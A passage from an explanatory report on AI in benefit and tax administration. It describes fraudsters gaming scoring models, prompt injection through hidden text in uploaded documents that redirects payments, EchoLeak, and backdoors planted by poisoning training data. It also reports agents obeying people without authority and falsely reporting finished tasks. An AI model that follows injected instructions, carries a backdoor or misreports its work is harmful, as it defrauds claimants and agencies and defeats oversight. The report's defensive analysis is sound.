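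The researchers allowed changes to every feature and did not check whether real traffic could produce them, so these rates may overstate how often practical attacks would succeed. An agency should still ask for a comparison with random changes when it tests its own model, because if random changes work, a fraudster can succeed without skill by making enough attempts.

### The UK's advances model in use

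Overpayments came to 8.5% of DWP's Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, down from 9.7% the year before, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor. Fraud across all benefits cost an estimated £6.8 billion. DWP bases these estimates largely on checks of a statistical sample of claims, so they can include fraud that no model flagged. The auditor qualified the accounts for the 38th year because fraud and error were still too high.

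The advances model deals with a small part of benefit fraud. In 2024-25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, and it estimates that between nothing and £60 million of this was fraud or error. DWP's most senior official told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. It had identified about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) calculates that these requests were less than 0.2% of advances a year, and reports that DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool.

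DWP states that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection, but most of its flags could still be wrong. At the top of DWP's range, fraud and error accounted for 7.5% of the money. If the same share of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of the model's flags would be correct. At the middle of the range, about 11% would be.

Fraud on advances has fallen a great deal since 2020, when the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 fraudulent claims over 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. Schofield credits the fall to DWP's controls as a whole. However, DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, and infers the level from wider statistics. If the model catches fewer frauds, it could therefore be because there is less fraud or because fraudsters have learned to evade the model.

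The harm to honest claimants is easier to see. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was more likely to refer people in some age groups even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model wasn't working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. When staff approved a referred request, the median delay was only one day, but the applicant may have needed the advance to buy food.

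### Whether to keep the model secret

DWP's public record of the model leaves out its architecture, datasets and how often DWP uses it. Trendall counted 17 withheld fields. DWP relies on an exemption in freedom of information law for material that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. It also refuses to publish details of the model's trials, on the grounds that fraudsters could use them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*.

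In the SyRI case, the Dutch government refused to disclose the risk model or the warning signs, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court accepted that there was a pressing social need to fight fraud and that the law had a legitimate purpose. But it could not check the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had produced a report on them, though the report could stay on a register for two years. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against such a report. It also could not tell whether the safeguards against bias were adequate, which was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI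 only in what it called problem districts.

Human Rights Watch (2020) defended the ruling, arguing that people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them without information about the model. The court left room for some secrecy, because it required insight into the model and its warning signs or at least further legal safeguards to compensate.

Secrecy deters amateurs much more than organised fraudsters. In the example of the £1,000 benefit, it doesn't change the £100 cost of faking a point, but it adds the cost of finding the threshold. Suppose that search costs £600 in refused claims and used-up identities. A lone cheat then has £400 left to spend and can profitably fake fewer than four points, instead of almost ten. A gang that makes 200 false claims spreads the £600 over all of them, at £3 each, and can still fake almost ten points on each. Changing the model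 often would force the gang to search again, but it wouldn't help if the new model relied on the same easily faked facts.

Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. They accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well. The agencies' objection to full publication also has some merit. If the score depends on unverified statements that are easy to make, publishing the weights and the threshold gives every amateur the information that the gang had to pay for.

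But an honest person who has been flagged needs to know that the agency suspects her, which facts about her it relied on and how to correct them. She rarely needs the model's weights. If the agency has confused her with a neighbour of the same name, she can point this out without knowing how much the mistake added to her score. Such explanations would also help a gang that collected hundreds of them, so it is safer to give them after an investigator has looked at the case than to attach them automatically to every refusal. Telling flagged people nothing mostly protects the agency against amateur fraudsters, and it makes mistakes harder to correct for honest people like the 19,800 in the earlier example.

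### Random checks, outside review and facts that are hard to fake

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds checks to the model of Hardt and colleagues. The total cost of faking becomes the cost of the change plus the chance of detection times the loss if caught. In one example, faking a statement about assets costs 0.2, honestly earning a qualification costs 0.6, and getting caught costs 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the qualification instead.

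Suppose a cheat who is caught loses the £1,000 benefit and pays a £3,000 penalty. If the agency thoroughly checks a random 10% of claims, cheating has an expected cost of £400 on top of the cost of faking, so it is profitable only for people less than six points short. Checking 25% would remove the profit altogether. But someone using a stolen identity will probably never pay the penalty and risks only the £1,000. The 10% checks then add an expected cost of just £100, and faking up to nine points is still worthwhile. Random checks work best against people who claim in their own names, so they don't replace the identity check.

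Random checks still work when everybody knows about them, unlike a secret threshold. They also produce labels that don't depend on the model's scores. If the agency in the earlier example checked 10,000 of its million claims at random, it would expect to find about 100 frauds, including some that the model had scored as safe. Those cases would reveal new methods of evasion and correct some of the false labels in the training data. DWP's control group can serve part of this purpose if it includes enough low-scoring requests.

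Each check can lead to a false accusation, so more checking isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of checking is just enough to deter cheating. They also find that an organisation which doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer fewer checks and harsher penalties than are best for society. Benefits agencies have this incentive, since a wrongly accused claimant bears most of the harm.

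Independent reviewers can examine a model without publishing it. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, investigated whether the advances model discriminated against them. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed IMA staff classified information during a site visit, and they were satisfied that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. Yet DWP's own assessment had found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals. Both can be true if the model uses other features that are more common among foreign claimants, so a reviewer needs to test the model's results as well as check its inputs.

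Such a review doesn't explain an individual decision, and the agency may still decide what the public learns. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can complain when an agency misuses an exemption under freedom of information law, but have no such route for the government's register of algorithms. People can't ask for a review of a system they don't know exists, and MPs found that only 11 of the register's 125 records mentioned fraud in February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

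Agencies can also base the score on facts that are hard to fake. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) tested models that recognise fraudulent websites. The models did very well in ordinary tests, but half of the successful evasions needed changes totalling no more than two units on the paper's cost scale, where the easiest single change counted as one. For every model, three features accounted for more than 78% of the evasion. Removing or verifying a few weak features may therefore prevent more evasion than replacing the whole model.

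In a benefits system, a wage reported by an employer is harder to fake than one entered by the claimant. The agency may already have the more reliable record. The National Audit Office reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 because it did not account for claimants' income from other benefits, and argues that DWP could reduce such overpayments by making better use of its own data. If DWP looks up that income itself, claimants cannot misstate it.

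Using other authorities' records is more intrusive than relying on a claimant's own statement, and those records contain mistakes that the claimant may never see. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data held by different authorities, many of which a claimant would have struggled to falsify. The court criticised the law behind SyRI for paying too little attention to data minimisation, the principle that an agency should use no more personal data than it needs. An agency that replaces a claimant's statement with another authority's record should tell the claimant what the record contains and let them correct it before it affects a payment.

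## Hidden instructions to assistants and agents that handle cases

To cheat a scoring model, someone has to change the facts it receives about a claim. An attacker can also give instructions to a language model by writing them in the letters, emails and attachments it reads. This attack is called prompt injection, and the medical letter with the hidden line was an example. It is more dangerous when the model is part of an agent that can update records or send payments.

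### Why a model can mistake a letter for an order

An agent works from one running text, called its context. As Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, the context begins with the developer's description of the agent's job and tools. The agent adds the user's request and sends everything to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. After a few rounds, the context may contain the developer's rules, an official's request and a stranger's letter, with no enforced boundary between them.

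Web developers had a similar problem with databases. An attacker could type a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can put labels around the letter to mark it as data, but the labels are also text, and the model interprets them by probability instead of a fixed rule. Choi and colleagues found that models often accept crude imitations of these labels that conventional software would reject.

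In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. NCSC-IE gives the example of a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a file, email or website that the model will read while working for somebody else. Indirect attacks are the bigger problem for an agency that handles cases, because most of its work is reading documents from strangers.

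### From an uploaded document to a misdirected payment

Suppose a council uses an AI agent to process applications for help with rent. A tenant uploads a tenancy agreement from a fake letting agent. The agreement contains text about the landlord's bank account, addressed to any AI system that reads it, in white type that an official would not see on the page. The council's software extracts all the text from the file, including the white type, and adds it to the AI agent's context.

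An official then asks the agent to prepare the case. The model correctly finds the rent and the address, but it also treats the hidden text as part of its task and returns a tool call to change the payment details. The software that receives this call cannot determine why the model made it, and checks only whether the agent's account is allowed to change payment details. The account has that permission, so the software makes the change and the next rent payment goes to the attacker.

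In its summary, the agent may report only that the application is complete. The council's records would show an authorised account making a permitted change, so an investigator would also need to know what the model had read.

A hidden instruction can do harm without moving money, by keeping information from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A hidden instruction makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In a benefits office, the same attack could hide an appeal until the time limit had passed.

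### EchoLeak and the lack of public cases

A public body can be exposed to this kind of attack without building its own agent. In 2025 researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. According to NCSC-IE, the employee did not have to act on the email. If Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, it would collect confidential information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's servers.

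Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected, but they could not easily have checked this, because the data would have left through a tool that staff were supposed to use. The fix closed one route for stealing data, but Copilot still has to read emails from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions.

Few, if any, prompt injections into governments' own AI systems have been publicly confirmed. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a different kind of incident, in which the agents were the attackers and the targets were ordinary websites. AI agents looking for public data appear to have tried to hack the websites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada.

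Injections are nevertheless used outside laboratories. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. An official's agent could therefore encounter an injection on a large company's website as well as in a criminal's email. The lack of confirmed government cases is only weak evidence that agencies are safe, because a successful attack can still produce a normal-looking summary.

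### How often attacks succeed

A large public competition gives a rough idea of how vulnerable these models are. Dziemian and colleagues recruited 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final response. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

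Unlike a typical outsider, the participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But they gave attackers only one turn with the agent, whereas a claimant may correspond with an agency for months.

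Newer models do better. The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, turned some of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports the chance that an attacker gets through after a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
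| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Most of the other companies' models had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The results also varied with how the agent worked. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts when the agent used tools directly, but 4.1% did when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. An agency may have to use the riskier method if its old case system has no other way for software to connect to it.

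A fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, after the benchmark gained 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. Some other testing conditions had also changed, but the comparison suggests that an agency shouldn't rely on an old score.

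Attackers who adapt to the model do much better still. In one test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each. The attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 scenarios. Detectors that inspect incoming text for injections cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. A criminal outside an agency wouldn't normally be able to practise this way, though an employee might.

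In that test, the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 all came from requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's product passes a request to the older model when a separate safeguard flags it as possible hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An agency therefore needs test results for the whole product it is buying, including any model that answers in place of the advertised one.

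TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate on direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, but that indirect attacks, which arrived through tools and outside content, succeeded more often. OpenAI had trained the model on injections written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and found that it became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, though this doesn't establish how well it resists a different attacker.

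Buyers can't easily compare developers' injection results. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four ways of using its models and showed the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one kind of use, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. More detailed reporting isn't always clearer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised an earlier Anthropic card for reporting weaker resistance to injection beneath a reassuring headline.

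### Why one attempt is the wrong measure

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the chance is 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. An attacker could make that many attempts by sending one email to 1,000 officials whose agents summarise their inboxes.

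Attempts are not fully independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for very strong attacks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula overstates the danger, predicting 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Still, a system that fails 63% of the time when an attacker can make 100 attempts isn't safe to leave in charge of payments.

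An attacker can often rent the model the agency uses and practise privately, so limiting how often someone can submit documents would help only against attackers who have to practise on the agency's own system. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. The agency may therefore see only the attempt that works.

A long run of failed attacks also does not prove that an assistant is secure. The software developer Simon Willison commented on an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000 for similar attacks, and a more skilled attacker might do better. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder, but advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

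### Can a model ever be immune?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better training cannot remove the problem completely. They think checking whether a document contains an instruction is often the wrong test. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. That statement isn't an instruction, but the agent should probably prepare the refund if it is true and should not if it is false. A defence that makes the agent ignore everything in the email would also block genuine approvals.

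Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their alternative on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether information may properly be shared depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a benefits office with the patient's consent, but not to the patient's landlord. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can defeat this test by giving false information about any of these factors, such as who sent a request or whether somebody consented.

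The formal argument rests on two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department approved the refund. In the other, an attacker made up the approval. Even after the agent has checked everything it can, the evidence is the same in both, so the agent must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore falls for the attack with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that falls for only one in ten such attacks will refuse nine in ten of the matching genuine requests.

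Training can change *p*, but the agent needs more evidence to tell the two situations apart. It could look up the approval in the finance system, check a digital signature or ask the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof does not show that two indistinguishable situations will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. They argue informally that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

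That informal step is more convincing for some services than for others. An agent that issues certificates of residence may be able to check every relevant fact in a government register, but one that handles hardship payments has to consider family breakdowns, lost wallets and letters from charities, which it often cannot verify before the applicant needs the money.

Experiments show that a false context can persuade an assistant to do things the user never asked for. In these tests, an email assistant had a tool for sending messages, but the user had asked it only to read and summarise. A second model wrote emails to make the assistant send a message, revising them up to 15 times in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged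 on other companies' models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Detectors offered little help against a related kind of attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a program that looks for injections, on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant was authorised to act. Prompt Guard did hardly better than guessing at telling the emails apart, because nothing in the wording alone showed that the claim was false.

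Clear instructions from the user did help when nobody was attacking. In another test, an email thread contained both a permitted task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases, but in none when the user stated that outside messages needed their approval. The same instruction reduced the rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, from 65% to 12%. It therefore makes sense for agencies to tell an agent what it must not do, but the rule is still text that the model has to interpret correctly.

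In the main experiment, nothing outside the model checked whether the user had authorised the email assistant to send anything. The 96.7% rate is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement alone, but it does not show that an attacker could get past a separate control on sending.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the model should propose actions and separate software should authorise them. If that software can't establish who gave an instruction, it should refuse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also recommend a layer outside the model that checks claims against reliable records. This approach assumes that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and is meant to limit the consequences. Kasneci and Kasneci do not measure how much the controls slow or restrict an agent, but each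 one clearly reduces the time savings or flexibility that an agency hoped to gain.

The most basic limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The agent in the rent example needs to read one application but doesn't need to change bank details or open every tenant's file. Without permission to change bank details, the hidden text couldn't have redirected the payment.

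In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, stored files and unrestricted ability to run commands, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Agents obeyed people with no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and believed people who lied about who they were. Some attacks failed, and the study wasn't designed to measure how often agents would misbehave, but one hijacked agent with that much access could do a lot of damage.

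Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access each task needs, takes staff time because somebody has to define and update the permissions. It also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that can open only one case may miss that the same landlord appears in twenty others. Agencies will be tempted to avoid these drawbacks by granting broad access, a problem that NCSC-IE calls excessive agency.

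A second limit is to separate the model that reads untrusted documents from the one that acts. The first model has no tools and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as the monthly rent and the date of the agreement. The second model receives only that form. The form has no field for a hidden instruction to change a bank account, so the instruction never reaches the second model.

However, the form also leaves out useful information that its designer didn't expect. If a tenant writes that she has fled a violent partner and needs letters sent elsewhere, the form may have no field for this. The agency has to provide a way to pass such cases to an official, and pay to run a second model. An attacker can also make the reader enter a false rent. Choi and colleagues found that attacks disguising false data as trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time against advanced defences, which had kept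 the success rate of injected instructions to 0.7% or less. Separation therefore works best when the agency checks important entries against another source.

A fixed list of actions limits what the actor can do with the form. The council's software might let the actor request a missing document, calculate an award or pass the case to an official, and reject every other call. The list can also restrict the details, for example by allowing payments only to an account the council has already verified. Microsoft has developed a related control called FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it uses information-flow control to prevent indirect injections. Information-flow control means that software tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules about what that data may influence.

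If an agent can take only the actions on a fixed list, staff have to handle anything unusual, and somebody has to revise the list when the law changes. A permitted action can also do harm. An agent that may only request documents could still ask a claimant for the same one every week and delay her money for months. Limiting how often the agent can repeat an action would reduce this risk.

### When a tired official approves everything

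The remaining safeguard is to have a person approve important actions, especially payments. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. A change to a landlord's bank account might count as high-risk, in which case an official would phone the landlord on a number already on file rather than one from the new document.

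Approval takes a lot of staff time if officials do it properly. If an office receives 600 payment requests a day and each takes five minutes to check, the checks take 50 hours a day, which is the work of about seven full-time officials. One official could click through all 600 in less than three and a half hours by spending 20 seconds on each, but 20 seconds isn't long enough to read a tenancy agreement.

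*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias as weaknesses of systems that depend on human approval. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. The rarity of false requests encourages both. If one request in 1,000 is false, an official who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and look very efficient, but will let through an average of three false payments every five days.

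The official may not have the right evidence either. An agent's summary can leave out the attack, and Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. The approval screen should take the old and new bank details directly from the payment system and show the original document. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that officials write reasons for important decisions in their own words. Writing reasons makes it harder to approve payments automatically, but it takes time, so it makes sense to reserve it for a small number of risky payments. Officials also need the authority to refuse a payment, and managers who judge them only on speed will undermine that authority.

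### Applying the limits to the Irish tax scenario

NCSC-IE's invented scenario of hijacked tax agents shows why the controls have to be in the right place. Because the criminal gets in through the coordinating platform and not through hidden text in a tax return, separating the reader from the actor would not have prevented the break-in, and neither would a better-trained model. The other limits could have stopped much of what followed:

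| Step in the scenario | Limit that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The criminal takes over the coordinating platform | None of these limits; the authority needed to fix or isolate the flawed software |
| The agents bypass the fraud checks | A fixed rule in the payment system that rejects any refund without a completed check |
| The agents switch off warning flags | Least privilege: agents can add flags, but only officials can remove them |
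| The agents issue refunds in bulk | Human approval, plus a cap on the total that agents can release |
| The agents misclassify honest tax returns | Partly human approval, if officials review changes that affect taxpayers |
| The criminal copies taxpayers' data | Least privilege: each agent can open only its current cases and send data only to approved systems |

These limits work only if the criminal can't change them from the hijacked platform. If the platform holds the list of permitted actions, the criminal can add "issue refund without a check". The payment system therefore has to enforce its own rules, using accounts that the platform cannot control. The criminal must also be unable to take over an official's account through the platform and use it to approve refunds.

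The criminal could also stay below the threshold for human approval. If officials review only refunds above €1,000, a hijacked agent can issue thousands of refunds of €999. A daily cap would limit the damage and let the authority decide in advance how much it is prepared to risk. If agents can release no more than 200 refunds a day without approval, each worth at most €500, the authority can still lose up to €100,000 a day through this route, but no more, even if the criminal fully controls the agents. The cap will delay some honest taxpayers' refunds on busy days, so the authority also needs enough officials to deal with the queue.

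## Poisoned data, tampered models and compromised suppliers

A cap on refunds protects taxpayers only if the payment system runs the software the tax authority meant to install. Someone who alters an AI system before the authority receives it can build in the result they want, and won't need to feed it deceptive inputs later. The authority may never have had an unaltered version to compare it with.

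### From the training data to the latest update

Data poisoning means planting data in a model's training material to change what the model learns. Suppose a council buys an assistant that answers tenants' questions about help with rent. The model developer first trains a model on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. The supplier then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as housing questions with good answers. Outside contractors often write these examples, and a dishonest one could add some that teach the model something else.

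Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Anyone who can overwrite the file that stores the weights can change the model directly, which NCSC-IE calls model poisoning. The supplier runs the model on a rented server, together with software packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. An attacker can tamper with a package or break into the server.

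The supplier also connects the assistant to the council's documents. When a tenant asks about appeals, the software retrieves the relevant page and adds it to the model's context. If somebody has changed the deadline on that page from one month to three, the assistant will repeat the false deadline. A prompt-injection detector would miss this attack because it needs no hidden instruction.

Attackers can still tamper with the system after launch, because each update can bring new weights or packages. Kiribuchi and colleagues also describe systems that developers regularly fine-tune on data from daily use, so a false statement a user types this month may become training data next month.

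*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a real case of data poisoning. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Some poisoning makes a model obviously worse. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and in 2016 Twitter users flooded it with racist and misogynistic messages. According to NCSC-IE, Tay was posting similar messages within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline. A less obvious decline shows up in ordinary tests. If poisoned data makes the council's assistant miscalculate rent support, it will do badly on test cases with known answers, unless the attacker has altered those answers too.

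A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose the council also has a model that reads claims and flags suspicious ones, and a contractor has trained it to pass any claim whose comments box contains a certain string of ten letters and digits. The council tests the model on 50,000 old claims, none of which contains the string, so it does as well as a clean model. Guessing the string is impractical, because trying all of the roughly 3.7 quadrillion possibilities at a million a second would take 116 years.

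Testing a model with inputs similar to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. Souly and colleagues tested some of their backdoored models with strings that resembled the trigger, and the models still behaved normally. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, one of which might be the name of an agency that never appears in the developer's tests.

After planting a backdoor, attackers usually still have to get the trigger into the system. This is easy in a public service, since anyone can fill in a claim form.

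### How 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the share stayed fixed, an attacker would need more poisoned documents as models and their training data grew, which would make the attack less practical.

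Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and the larger ones mostly received more text, as they would in practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

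The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they trained an existing model to answer harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. This result may matter more to a public body, because a few contractors can write a large part of a fine-tuning set, while the developer's web data comes from millions of people.

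The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that makes a model approve false claims might need more documents. The largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the web data survives later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

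The study is good evidence against a supplier's argument that billions of clean pages would drown out any poisoned ones. It doesn't show that anyone can hijack a leading model with 250 web pages.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

A poisoning attack can even depend on clean data to work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from such lists if it starts as a copy of the model that wrote them. But a copy trained on these 5,000 lists alone never answered in German.

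The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training links German mainly to the number task, and an ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only thing that could explain it. Their simplified formula for how much of the trait appears after the trigger is

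*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*<sub>c</sub>))

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that closely matches the poison. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% does not independently confirm the formula.

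The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples in which an assistant is instructed only to pass the grading of its work, and cheats to do so. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, so a tester who used only ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

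These results can be reconciled with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. All of the models in Souly's study were trained on plenty of clean text without the trigger, which already provided the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

A council could activate the backdoor by accident. It might train a trial model on a contractor's 5,000 examples, find nothing wrong, and then add 100,000 clean cases of its own. Those cases could provide the contrast needed to activate the backdoor. The council should therefore test the model trained on the combined data, although those tests can still miss the trigger.

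Clarke and colleagues studied two small language models and a simple image classifier. They mostly used a lightweight form of fine-tuning and created the poisoned data themselves. In the German experiment, the attack needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a leading model or in data from a real attacker.

### Training data that passes screening

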